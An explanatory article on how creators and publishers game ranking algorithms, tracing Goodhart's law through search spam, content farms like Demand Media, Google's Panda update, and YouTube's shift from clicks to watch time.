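# How creators and publishers game ranking algorithms, and how platforms respond

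## Why a measure fails when the people it ranks can respond

A ranking algorithm is a program that puts content in order before a person sees it. Search engines, social networks and video sites all depend on one, because each holds far more material than anyone could look through. The order matters a great deal to producers (anyone whose content a platform ranks, such as a video maker, a newspaper or a political party), because people mostly look at what comes first, and attention brings advertising income, customers or votes. Producers therefore study what raises an item's rank and supply more of it. When they find a way to rise that is easier than making something better, people call this gaming the algorithm. Platforms respond by changing the algorithm or penalising producers who game it, and producers adjust again.

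### How a feed puts posts in order

The usual outline of ranking comes from *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* by Mosseri (2018), who ran Facebook's feed at the time. Ranking starts with an inventory, the content the algorithm can choose from. It then uses signals about each item to predict what the user will do with it, and turns the predictions into a score.

An engineering post by Facebook (2021) follows these steps for an imaginary user called Juan. Since Juan last logged in, one friend has posted a video of her morning run and another a photo of his cocker spaniel. From the type of post, its age and Juan's past dealings with each friend, the system estimates the probability that he will like each item, and separately the probabilities that he will comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability $Y$ by a weight $w$ and adds up the results:

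$$V = w_1Y_1 + w_2Y_2 + \dots + w_kY_k$$

The item with the highest $V$ goes to the top. The average user has more than 1,000 candidate posts a day, so a light model first cuts the list to about 500 and a heavier one scores those. A last pass reorders the posts slightly so that Juan does not get one video after another. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public document that the company updated in June 2026, describes much the same stages.

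That process covers people and pages Juan already follows. For suggested posts, the inventory is a portion of all the public content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. A producer who can get into the suggestions competes for every user at once, and so has more to gain from finding out what the formula ranks highly than one who has to win followers one at a time. Search engines work in much the same way, except that the user's query narrows the inventory and the main prediction is how well a page answers the query.

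Companies usually keep their weights private, but X, formerly Twitter, published its working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code, the model predicts about sixty actions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Reporting the post has a weight of −234, which started a false rumour that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, and the formula doesn't count what other people have done.

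A hypothetical example shows the incentive. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it, and each adds 0.05 to the score, for a total of 0.10. The writer then rewords the post so that it is slightly irritating but no better. The chance of a like drops to 5%, the chance of a reply rises to 4%, and the score more than doubles to 0.225.

### What engagement stands in for

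Engagement means recorded user actions, such as likes, replies, clicks, shares and watch time. Facebook says its aim is "long-term value" for its users. It can't record value directly, so it treats a like as a signal that an item has value for someone. With more than two billion users and more than 1,000 candidate posts for each, the system has to make over two trillion judgements a day, far too many to ask users about. Facebook asks a small number of survey questions about which interactions people found meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and uses the answers to decide how much each kind of action should count.

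So the formula substitutes engagement for value, and predicted engagement for actual engagement. Meta describes its aim as showing people "content you enjoy and find interesting", but says its models select "content you're most likely to engage with". Engagement used this way is a ranking proxy, a measurable quantity that a platform ranks by because it cannot measure value directly.

The proxy is imperfect before anyone games it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that clicks capture short-term impulses better than long-term benefit, and that companies collect them in settings designed to be hard to leave. Engagement also earns platforms advertising money, so they have some reason to tolerate these flaws.

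### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." Thomas and Uminsky recount that central banks in the early 1970s targeted monetary measures that had a stable relationship to inflation, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

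Neither wording specifies what makes a measure fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had first listed in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The terms for these mechanisms are now common in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The ranking examples here are illustrations.

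1. *Regressional*: choosing the items with the highest proxy also chooses the items with the luckiest errors. The most-clicked article of the day probably owes some of its clicks to a good photo or a quiet news morning, and is worth less than its clicks suggest.
2. *Extremal*: the proxy and the goal go together over the ordinary range and part company at the extremes. People tend to watch more of a video they like, but the video with the longest watch time of all may be one that they leave running while they sleep.
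3. *Causal*: whoever is in charge pushes the proxy up by a route that does not pass through the goal. A platform notices that good articles attract comments, adds a pop-up asking readers to comment, and gets more comments on the same articles.
4. *Adversarial*: somebody else, with a goal of their own, acts on the proxy. A publisher learns that clicks decide rank and rewrites its headlines to hide the point of the story.

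The regressional and extremal mechanisms can operate when a platform only sorts what already exists, while the causal mechanism requires the platform to intervene. The adversarial mechanism requires other people, and Garrabrant considers it the main one behind Goodhart's original observation.

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a failure is "adversarial" when an agent "with different goals than the regulator" (here, the platform) causes the collapse, although the word misleadingly suggests malice. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) states that failures among several agents do not require any of them to behave maliciously. A newspaper that sharpens its headlines wants subscribers, and may even want the platform to thrive, since its readers come from there. But it collects all the extra clicks from its own headline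 and bears only a tiny part of the harm when users lose trust in headlines generally. The limited number of places at the top of a feed is enough to make its goals conflict with the platform's.

The same thing happens offline. Thomas and Uminsky describe English hospitals that had to see emergency patients within four hours. Some cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room, and some left patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in time, but 69% of patients surveyed said they had been, a gap that could arise without any hospital meaning to harm its patients.

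Manheim and Garrabrant also give a small model of how an agent can use someone else's selection. Let the platform's metric be $M_R = G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is what the platform wants and $X$ is everything else that moves the metric. The agent wants $G_A$ and picks items for which $G_A \cdot X$ is large. In publishing, $X$ might be the curiosity that a headline arouses and $G_A$ the advertising income from a page. These may be unrelated at first, but a publisher can link them by putting its most teasing headlines on the pages that earn the most. When the platform sorts by clicks, it then fills the top of the feed with pages that earn the publisher a lot. Here the platform offers the publisher only rank. If the platform also rewards the metric itself, for example with a payment per view, Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which the British authorities in India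 paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that it is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics. The objection has some merit, since Manheim and Garrabrant accept that other people's reactions distort a measure in the same ways as the other categories, by adding error, pushing items to extremes or breaking causal links. A researcher who sees the correlation between clicks and worth fall on a platform therefore can't tell from that alone who caused it, and has to know whether the content changed.

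### Fixed and responding inventory

Two pressures therefore act on a ranking proxy. A platform can select harder from the content it already has, by predicting clicks more accurately or by showing only the top of the list. Or producers can change the content. The following example gives the true worth of four invented articles, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their clicks per 1,000 showings, before and after producers rewrite the headlines.

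| Article | True worth | Clicks before | Rank before | Clicks after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood report | 8 | 60 | 1 | 65 | 3 |
| Tax explainer | 9 | 50 | 2 | 55 | 4 |
| Phone review | 5 | 40 | 3 | 80 | 2 |
| Celebrity rumour | 2 | 30 | 4 | 120 | 1 |

With the original headlines, clicks are a decent proxy for worth (the correlation is about 0.90). If the platform shows all four articles, their average worth is 6. If it shows the top two, the average rises to 8.5. If it shows only the top one, worth falls to 8, because the flood report has slightly more clicks than the better tax explainer. This half-point loss comes from selecting too strictly from a fixed set of articles.

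After the rewriting, the correlation is about −0.98. Showing the top two gives an average of 3.5, and showing only the top one gives 2. The result gets worse each time the platform selects more strictly, even though it has not changed its formula and every author has more clicks than before.

The example assumes that the rumour gains more from a new headline than the tax explainer does. If every author had doubled their clicks, the order would have stayed the same. The assumption is plausible, because an author can make a headline more enticing if it doesn't have to match the article. But producers can also respond to a ranking by writing better articles, as long as better articles get more clicks. Game models of producers address which response gains them more. The table does, however, understate the possible harm, because it keeps the worth of each article constant. A misleading headline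 makes an article worse, and an author who sees how well the rumour did may stop writing tax explainers. The platform could undo the effect of the new headlines with a better formula, but that wouldn't replace the missing explainers.

Selection from a fixed inventory can also do more harm than half a point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how well a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error correlates with the goal among the top-scoring items. If goal and error both follow a bell curve, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. If the error has a thick tail, thicker than the goal's, the correlation at the top can turn negative, so that further selection does harm. Thick tails here would mean that a few items get enormous numbers of clicks for reasons unrelated to their worth, which seems plausible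 for the internet. For such cases, the paper derives a rough limit on how selective a ranking should be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, one should keep at least about the top half of the items, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. X's algorithm is roughly that selective, since it gathers a few thousand candidates and shows 35 posts.

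### Further, and faster

The claim to test is that a proxy degrades further and faster when producers respond to it than when a platform only optimises it over existing content. The claim could be right about how far the proxy degrades but wrong about how fast, or the reverse.

"Further" refers to how much worth is lost in the end. In the invented example, the best article is worth 9, and the platform's top choice is worth 8 when the inventory is fixed and 2 when producers respond. One general reason to expect such a gap is that the platform shows only the top of the list, so producers can change what users see by distorting the few items that reach it. But the gap may not always appear, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result implies that a platform could cause most of the loss without any response from producers if the errors in clicks have thick enough tails. A fair test would compare the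 worth of the top-ranked items with and without a response from producers, using the same formula and the same strictness. It would also have to account for users, whose tastes may shift with what they see. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate that kind of feedback and conclude that tests on fixed datasets miss it.

The claim that gaming does harm faster than sorting does is less obvious than it sounds. When a platform applies a new formula to a fixed inventory, the loss from sorting comes at once, then grows only as the prediction models improve. Producers have to notice the change, experiment and copy one another, so the harm they do starts at zero. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), put the adversarial mechanism last of the four because it tends to appear only at high levels of optimisation power. But that ordering is by power rather than time, and a large platform applies a great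 deal of power from the first day.

How quickly producers respond must depend partly on what they know. Garrabrant suggests keeping a proxy secret from the people it measures, at least if they are not superintelligent. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, commenting on an earlier release of Twitter's code, named gaming as one risk of publishing it, but added that platforms change their weights often anyway. Both points apply to X in 2026. According to one user's reading of the public code (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after 24 November, with three other values in between. Mick used an AI model to go through the release and posted the latest figure a day after it changed. Knowing a weight removes one of the delays before producers can exploit it. The frequent changes also make it hard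 to measure how quickly producers respond, because the formula seldom stays the same long enough to show how far they would have pushed it.

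## Search engines and the first content farms, to 2011

Producers gamed search engines long before social feeds existed. This was easy at first because the engines of the 1990s ranked pages largely by features that a page's owner could quickly change.

### Words and links

The oldest signal is the words on the page. A standard method scores a page $p$ for a query $q$ by adding up, over each word $t$ in the query:

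$$\text{score}(p,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{TF}(t,p)\times\text{IDF}(t)$$

TF (term frequency) is how often the word occurs on the page. IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is larger for rare words, so "wisteria" counts for more than "the". The formula is a decent proxy for relevance when people write for readers, since an article about pruning wisteria will mention wisteria often. But in the formula's simplest form, a page that repeats the word ten times as often scores ten times as high for it, and repeating a word takes almost no effort. Site owners did this on a large scale, a practice known as keyword stuffing.

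Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* lists several ways to manipulate a page's text. "Dumping" adds many unrelated words so that the page matches many queries, "weaving" scatters the wanted words through text copied from elsewhere, and "stitching" joins sentences from different pages. Such text would put visitors off, so site owners hid it. In a 2011 WNYC radio interview titled *Matt Cutts, head of Google's web spam team*, Cutts gave the example of white text on a white background.

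Links looked harder to fake, because somebody else normally has to make them. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which describes Google's original method, treats them as a mechanical measure of human interest and attention. A page scores highly if many pages link to it, and more so if those pages score highly themselves:

$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages on the web, $L(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Google's founders and their co-authors thought that a personalized version would be "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", since buying links on important sites costs money.

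Links turned out to be easy to make. The first term of the formula gives every page a small score to pass on, even if nobody links to it. Suppose a shopkeeper creates 1,000 empty pages that each contain one link, to his shop. Each page has a score of at least $0.15/N$ and passes on 85% of it, so the shop receives at least $1{,}000 \times 0.85 \times 0.15/N = 127.5/N$. The average page scores $1/N$, so the shop scores more than 120 times the average without needing a link from anyone else.

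Search engines can look for such link farms, so people also swapped links or left them in comments on other people's sites. According to Cutts, some broke into websites and inserted links visible only to search engines. Rankings also depended on the clickable text of links. *Manipulating search engine algorithms* (2007) examines "Google bombs", in which members of the public created links to a page to push it up the results for a chosen phrase. In early 2011 Google acted against the large retailers J.C. Penney, whose contractors had built up links illicitly, and Overstock, which had reportedly rewarded college students for linking to it.

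Google could punish these schemes one site at a time because they were plainly deceptive. An early version of the taxonomy, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004), defines spam as anything done to boost a page's rank "without improving the true value of a page". Search Engine Roundtable asks whether changing a company's name in a page title would then be spam. Content farms were an even harder case because they produced real articles with at least some value.

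### How a content farm chose its articles

A content farm produces large volumes of cheap content chosen for its expected ranking and advertising income. The name spread after Richard MacManus of the technology blog ReadWriteWeb used it in a critical post in December 2009, according to Poynter (2010). About.com had already built content around popular search terms. MediaShift's *Your guide to next generation content farms* (2010) describes a group of companies that shared the premise that online content pays only at a massive scale.

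The best known early content farm was Demand Media, a Californian company founded in 2006 that owned the how-to site eHow. In WNYC's *News Ex Machina*, Daniel Roth, who had written about the company for *Wired*, describes how it produced one article. Software compared popular searches with the prices advertisers paid to appear beside them, and picked out "cake" and "butterfly", a pair with good advertising rates and few existing articles. A second program found longer searches containing both words. Proofreaders, paid eight cents a headline, turned the result into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer chose the title from a list and wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor checked it for $2.50 before it went up on one of the company's websites.

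Demand Media forecast how much its content would earn before commissioning it. According to Malik, in *Inside the Mind of Demand Media's Richard Rosenblatt*, the system estimated an article's earnings over five years by multiplying the average price of an advertising click for a search query by the likely traffic. The company then divided the estimated earnings among the people who would make the article. Roth said that titles chosen this way were worth five times as much as those that experienced editors came up with. By the second quarter of 2010, the company was producing more than 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*.

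A flat fee also limited how much care a writer could take. One freelancer, in the blog post *Demand Media's Library* (2010), reported trying to finish each $15 article in about 20 minutes. At that speed the work paid $45 an hour. An extra hour of research per article would have cut that to about $11.

Duplicate articles showed the gap between the proxy and the reader's interest most clearly. In Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO*, Danny Sullivan found eHow articles titled "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards". A reader needs only one, but each matched a slightly different query and so had its own chance of ranking.

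Still, the farms sometimes made search better. Sullivan thought that plenty of Demand Media's content was helpful and plenty was substandard, and Roth judged some of it worthless and some "pretty good". When nobody has written about removing wasps from a swimming pool, even mediocre instructions improve what searchers can find. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking algorithm, had told the *Financial Times* that filling an information gap was "good for the world". The farms did harm when a cheap article outranked a better one or made the better one unprofitable to write, but no one seems to have measured how often that happened.

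### What an article cost and earned

The company's filing for its stock market flotation makes a rough calculation possible. The freelancer who wrote *Demand Media's Library* put the full cost of a $15 article at about $20, including title selection and editing. eHow earned $23.94 million in the first half of 2010 and held about 1.4 million articles and 150,000 videos:

$$\frac{\$23{,}940{,}000}{1{,}550{,}000}\approx \$15.45 \text{ per item in six months}$$

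At that rate, a $20 article pays for itself in just under eight months. Demand Media's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2011, shows income of $13.45 per thousand page views on the company's own sites in 2010. An article would therefore need only about 1,150 views in six months, or six a day, to earn $15.45.

This average probably overstates what the typical new article earned, since a few popular pieces may have brought in much of the money. The company's own figure implies a lower return. *Demand Media* (2010), from the blog Managing Greatness, reports that articles eHow published in the third quarter of 2008 had an internal rate of return of 58% by June 2010. The company defines this as an annual rate, after certain running costs. If the income arrived evenly, each $20 spent had brought back about $30 in 22 months, compared with $57 based on the simple average. The blogger, who worked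 for a competitor, suspected that the company had picked a good quarter.

Even $30 on $20 is an excellent return if the traffic continues. But the company as a whole had a net loss of $22 million in 2009 and $5 million in 2010. It also depended on Google, which supplied about 60% of eHow's page views and many of its advertisements. Google took a cut of the advertising income, so it had a financial reason to tolerate the farms.

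### The Panda update

Singhal and Cutts acknowledged that Caffeine, the indexing system Google launched in 2010, had helped make "shallow content" more visible, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*. The decline in search results that users complained about in 2010 therefore reflected Google's indexing change as well as what producers did.

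Demand Media went public on 26 January 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011) reported that the company ended its first day worth nearly $1.9 billion, more than the New York Times Company. Four weeks later Google announced a change to its algorithm, known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries in the United States. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) says the change was meant to lower the rank of sites that copied others, added little value or were "just not very useful", and to raise sites with original research and reporting.

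Singhal and Cutts explained the method in an interview with Steven Levy of *Wired*. Google asked raters questions about a sample of sites, such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card details and whether it had too many advertisements. Engineers then used the answers to train a classifier, a program that learned which measurable features distinguished the sites raters trusted from those they did not, and could then score sites no rater had seen.

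Panda kept words and links in the ranking formula and added a signal that was more expensive to fake. A farm could match a query with just a headline, but to resemble a site that people trust, it had to pay for better articles or give up some advertising. The classifier's score was still a proxy, and it offered protection only while good imitations were expensive to produce. AI-written articles have since put that in doubt.

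Panda's other important feature was its site-wide score. When a search engine ranks each page separately, a farm risks only the $20 it spends on a bad article. With a site-wide score, every bad article can reduce the income from all the others. Suppose eHow, which had a total income of about $63 million in 2010, adds 10,000 weak articles that cost $200,000 and earn $310,000 a year, in line with the average above. If they lower the site's score enough to cut its existing income by 1%, eHow loses $630,000 a year, which is more than the new articles earn.

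Google's evidence that Panda worked came from a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda affected 84% of the several dozen domains that users had blocked most, though Google had not used the blocking data to build it. This is decent evidence that Panda caught sites people disliked, but it does not show how many good sites Panda also caught, because demoting every site on the web would have affected 100% of the blocked domains.

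### What happened to the farms

The first version of Google's algorithm update missed its most famous target, eHow. Data from Sistrix, a firm that tracks search rankings, showed eHow unharmed while its competitor Mahalo fell, according to *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011). eHow stood to gain from its rivals' losses.

In April, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to demote more low-quality sites. In some high-confidence cases, it also used data on the sites that people blocked (Google, 2011). The additions affected only about 2% of American queries, but this time eHow lost traffic. Sistrix estimated that eHow's visibility in search had fallen by 66%, a figure that the site's owner rejected as "significantly overstated", according to Adweek's *Demand Media*. Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011)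 reports the owner's own figures, a 20% fall in visits from search engines and a 12% fall in page views. Visibility and traffic are different measures, since a page can drop several places for many queries that few people type.

By November 2011, Demand Media's shares had lost nearly 69% of their value since the flotation, although page views across its own sites rose 26% that year and revenue also grew. TheDomains' *Demand Media Reports & Beats Estimates* (2012) ranked eHow as the 13th-largest web property in the United States in late 2012. But its monthly American visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*.

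Soon after the April update, Demand Media offered selected writers up to $350 for a feature article. Adweek's *Google Behind Sudden Demand Media Pay Boost* attributed the offer to Google. In the last quarter of 2011 the company removed old content and wrote off $5.9 million, which made sense if weak pages were hurting the ranking of its other pages. It also planned fewer short articles for eHow and more video and longer pieces, and warned investors that each item might cost more to make. When a ranking makes cheap content unprofitable, then, producers can respond by spending more on content. The company's accounts don't show whether readers found the new articles better.

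The timing is relevant to the claim that gaming does its damage faster than a platform does. Demand Media had taken about four years to accumulate two million articles. Google's changes took effect within weeks, while the company took most of the year to begin clearing out its library.

Panda also hurt sites that were not content farms. Some smaller publishers, including some with many advertisements, found their pages ranked lower or missing from the results, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for*. Not all of these were mistakes, since Google had asked its raters about heavy advertising. But a site-wide penalty is bound to hit some good pages on sites that also have bad ones. Cutts conceded in the week of the launch that "any change will have some losses", and Google gave no error rate in its announcement. Site owners could formally appeal penalties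 that Google's staff had imposed by hand. For those who lost traffic to the algorithm, Cutts could only suggest posting in a forum that Google employees monitored.

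## Thumbnails, titles and watch time on YouTube, 2012 to 2026

YouTube, Google's video site, had a similar problem while Google's search team was working on Panda. Viewers choose a video by its title and thumbnail (the small still image that represents it), and see what it contains only after they click. For years YouTube used the number of clicks a video received to decide whether to suggest it beside the player and on the homepage. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it.

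In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who took over search and recommendations in early 2011, described what happened when his team used machine learning to maximise clicks. The number of views shot up, but people were hopping quickly from one video to the next. Someone who wanted footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch landing and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. The view count rose when recommendations failed, because a viewer misled three times before finding the footage produced four views instead of the one that a good first suggestion would have produced.

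### The reply girls

The best-known people to exploit this were a few women whom users called "reply girls". YouTube let people post a video as a reply to another video. Megan Lee Heart, one of the reply girls, noticed that the algorithm put such replies near the top of the suggestions beside the original, according to LA Weekly. If she replied to a video on YouTube's homepage, she was almost sure to get thousands of views. The reply girls also copied the original's tags, the keywords that uploaders attach to a video, the Daily Dot reported. Their thumbnails showed their cleavage, and their videos were short and often had little to do with the original's subject.

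In *Confessions of a reply girl*, Eördögh reports that Alejandra Gaitan, a 24-year-old in Montreal, said she made roughly $15,000 a month from at least five videos a day. That is at most about $100 a video, for very little work. Heart put her rate at about $2,000 per million views, so the 47 million views on her main channel would have been worth about $94,000. She refined her method with each video, adding a neon arrow pointing at her chest and a word such as "FAIL" in bright yellow capitals.

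Many viewers were furious, and Gaitan estimated that 95% of the feedback she got was "pure hatred". But hostile comments and dislikes still raised a video's rank, because YouTube counted them as responses. Yogscast, a duo who made video-game commentaries in series, complained that it was losing views and money because its other episodes no longer appeared beside the one a viewer was watching.

YouTube's guidelines had always prohibited misleading titles and tags meant to inflate view counts, as Tubefilter (2008) reported, and repeat offenders could lose their accounts. But a reply girl could post a new video faster than users could get an old one removed, and she earned money from the ranking in the meantime.

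### From clicks to watch time

YouTube (2012) announced on 12 March that it would change its suggestions, and three days later it made watch time, the time people spend watching, the main factor. In its simplest form, the new measure is the probability $c$ that a person who sees the thumbnail will click, multiplied by the average time $t$ that people then watch:

$$W = c \times t$$

A WNYC Studios interviewer asked Goodrow about a viewer who clicks on a reply girl's two-minute video and leaves after four seconds. The table compares such a video with an honest one. Its figures are invented, except for the four seconds.

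| | Reply video | Honest video |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 showings | 100 | 40 |
| Average viewing time | 4 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Total watch time | 400 seconds | 3,600 seconds |

The reply video ranks higher by clicks, with 2.5 times as many as the other video, but lower by watch time, with only one-ninth as much. To catch up on watch time, its maker would have to get 900 clicks per 1,000 showings or add enough content to hold the average viewer for 36 seconds. Unlike $W$, YouTube's actual measure also took account of what viewers watched afterwards.

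Views across the site fell by about 20% in one day, while the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. Producers can't replace a site's videos overnight, so the drop came almost entirely from reordering existing videos, which shows how quickly a platform can change what people see. The producers had been slower, as Gaitan started in the summer of 2011, the reply girls dominated the suggestions from November to February, and by the peak she had about a dozen imitators.

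The rise in watch time is weaker evidence that viewers were better off, because YouTube was now trying to increase it. Longer viewing also let the company show more advertisements. But the change clearly hurt some creators of misleading videos. Goodrow recalled a call from one man who had quit his job to make them and now feared he couldn't pay his mortgage.

YouTube staff gave different accounts of the motive for the change. Goodrow told WNYC Studios that it was not just a reaction to the reply girls and had been in progress since the previous year. His colleague Laura Lee told a conference that it came out of a search for ways to stop people from gaming the system with thumbnails, according to Digital Trends' *YouTube’s ‘Time Watched’ signal was implemented because of misleading thumbnail previews*.

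Heart said her income fell by "around 800 percent", which is impossible but suggests a steep drop. Eördögh reported in *Why YouTube's reply girls are here to stay* that some reply girls had returned by manipulating tags more heavily. Heart uploaded 19 videos in 24 hours to a new channel, which reached 766,000 views in a little over a week, worth about $1,500 at her old rate. Gaitan said she was making her replies more personal and substantial, which is roughly what YouTube wanted.

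### What producers did with watch time

YouTube extended the new measure to its search results in October 2012, but creators had already begun to adapt. In September, YouTube (2012) reported that some were making their videos shorter, so that viewers would watch a larger percentage of each one, and that others were making them longer to collect more minutes. The company warned that neither tactic would necessarily work. Shortening a video doesn't add to anyone's viewing time, and a longer one may bore people.

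The warning about long videos was only partly right, as an invented example shows. A cook makes a four-minute recipe video, and the average viewer watches 70% of it, or 2.8 minutes. She then extends it to 11 minutes by adding a story about her holiday and a tour of her kitchen. The average viewer now watches only 40%, but that is 4.4 minutes, 57% more than before. The padding increases watch time as long as the average viewer watches more than about 25% of the longer video.

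Delaying what the title promises works in a similar way. Ranking by watch time penalises a video that never shows the knockout it promised, but one that shows it in the ninth minute can collect up to nine minutes from everyone who waits. Viewers can skip ahead, which limits the trick, but creators still have a reason to delay because viewers may leave once they have seen the knockout.

In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, Josh Grunberg of the sports network Whistle Sports said his company was trying to generate watch time "because we know that’s favorable to YouTube". An executive at another video network called 10 to 16 minutes the "sweet spot". But a long video isn't necessarily padded. Will Video for Food, a blog by a YouTube creator, describes two daily vloggers whose 10- to 15-minute episodes ranked well years before the change because loyal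 fans watched them like a reality show.

Advertising gave producers another reason to stretch a video to ten minutes, regardless of how YouTube ranked it. Shorter videos could have only one advertising break, while those of ten minutes or more could have any number. Creators reportedly earned $3 to $5 per 1,000 views for each advertisement. A video with 100,000 views would then earn $300 to $500 with one break and $900 to $1,500 with three, if the extra breaks didn't drive viewers away. YouTube lowered the threshold for mid-video breaks to eight minutes in July 2020, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Turns On Post-Roll Ads By Default On All 10-Minute, Monetizing Videos* (2021), and it was still eight in February 2026, according to Dynamoi's *What Is the 10 Minute Rule?* (2026).

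### Kerkhof's study of the ten-minute threshold

In *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (2021), the economist Anna Kerkhof used the old ten-minute threshold to study how money changes what people make. Most creators didn't know about the threshold until November 2015, when YouTube introduced an editing tool that always showed the option of extra ad breaks. Kerkhof used data from January 2013 to January 2017 on German channels whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes before the tool appeared.

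Before November 2015, the lengths of creators' videos were spread smoothly around ten minutes. Afterwards they clustered just above ten minutes, especially on channels whose videos had already been close to that length. The share of videos between ten and fourteen minutes did not rise on channels without advertising. This is strong evidence that creators were adjusting the length of their videos to meet the ten-minute payment rule.

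Kerkhof asked whether these creators also changed their subjects. She counted a video as mainstream if it had at least one of the most-viewed 1% of tags in its category that month. Of the 10,599 channels with advertising, 2,513 had clearly shifted towards videos of ten to fourteen minutes. Comparing them directly with the other channels would be misleading, because creators who care a lot about money may be more likely both to lengthen their videos and to copy popular subjects.

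She got round this by using each channel's typical length before the tool. Somebody who usually made nine-minute videos could cross the line more easily than somebody who made three-minute ones, and since neither had known about the line, their distance from it was close to accidental. Each extra minute of typical length raised the probability that a channel would make the shift by about 2.9 percentage points. It also lowered the probability that a given video was mainstream by about 0.6 points. If the old length affected subjects only by making the shift easier, the effect of the shift itself is:

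$$\frac{-0.6}{2.9}\approx -0.2$$

That is a fall of about 20 percentage points from 44.8%. A later summary of the research, Kerkhof (2024), *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube* ("Advertising and topic diversity on YouTube"), gives the fall as 22.6 points. Kerkhof attributes the fall to viewers treating advertisements as a price. A creator who adds ad breaks to an ordinary make-up tutorial may lose viewers to hundreds of similar tutorials, while a creator with an unusual subject has fewer rivals.

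The incentive to stretch videos may therefore have made YouTube more varied, a better result than one would expect from gaming. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for bunching. A direct comparison of the two groups showed no difference, so the finding depends on the assumption about old lengths. Kerkhof supports that assumption by showing that old length had no clear relationship with changes in subject before November 2015. However, the method can't easily separate the effect of more advertising from that of longer videos, since a subject that fills eleven minutes may differ from one that fills seven. Tags are also an imperfect record of what a video contains, as the reply girls had shown.

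Quality may have fallen on the channels that made the shift, where likes dropped from 91% of all ratings to about 87%. Kerkhof notes that viewers may have been marking videos down for the extra advertisements rather than for lower quality, but either way their experience had become slightly worse.

The ten-minute rule had existed for years with little effect on these channels, mostly because creators didn't know about it. Once the new tool made it obvious, they reacted, and the effect on the subjects they covered kept growing over the following year.

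### How creators find out what works

YouTube tells creators a lot about how it measures them. In the month it switched to watch time, it gave its partners, the creators who share in advertising income, a report of how long people spent on each video, according to YouTube's *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download* (2012). Another report showed how well a video held its audience. Producers can use these figures to see where people leave, and cut or move that part next time. Fine Brothers Entertainment, a production company, used them to decide where to put advertisements, and found that viewers were more likely to sit through a break around the five- or six-minute mark than later, Digiday reported.

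The most detailed account of how a large producer uses such figures is a guide for new employees that leaked in 2024. Its author appears to be Jimmy Donaldson (MrBeast), YouTube's top creator, according to Tubefilter's *MrBeast’s leaked production guide is a reminder that YouTube’s top creator does* (2024). In it, he estimates that he and his friends spent 20,000 to 30,000 hours studying what makes videos do well, sometimes for 20 hours at a stretch. They found, for example, that fewer viewers leave if the lighting is good at the start.

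He tells staff to care about three measures. Click-through rate is the share of people who click after seeing the thumbnail, so 10 million clicks from 100 million showings is 10%. Average view duration is how long people watch, and average view percentage is how much of the video they get through. Changing a video's length can raise one of these last two while lowering the other. The cook's padding raised the duration from 2.8 minutes to 4.4 but cut the percentage from 70% to 40%, and cutting the video to one minute would probably lower the duration and raise the percentage. To keep both high, a producer has to make a long video that people finish.

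That is difficult to do without giving viewers something they like, but MrBeast distinguishes it from what a film-maker would call quality. In a passage quoted in Larry Jordan's *Social Media Production Tips From MrBeast*, he says the company's first goal is "to make the best YOUTUBE videos possible", not the funniest, the best looking or the highest quality videos.

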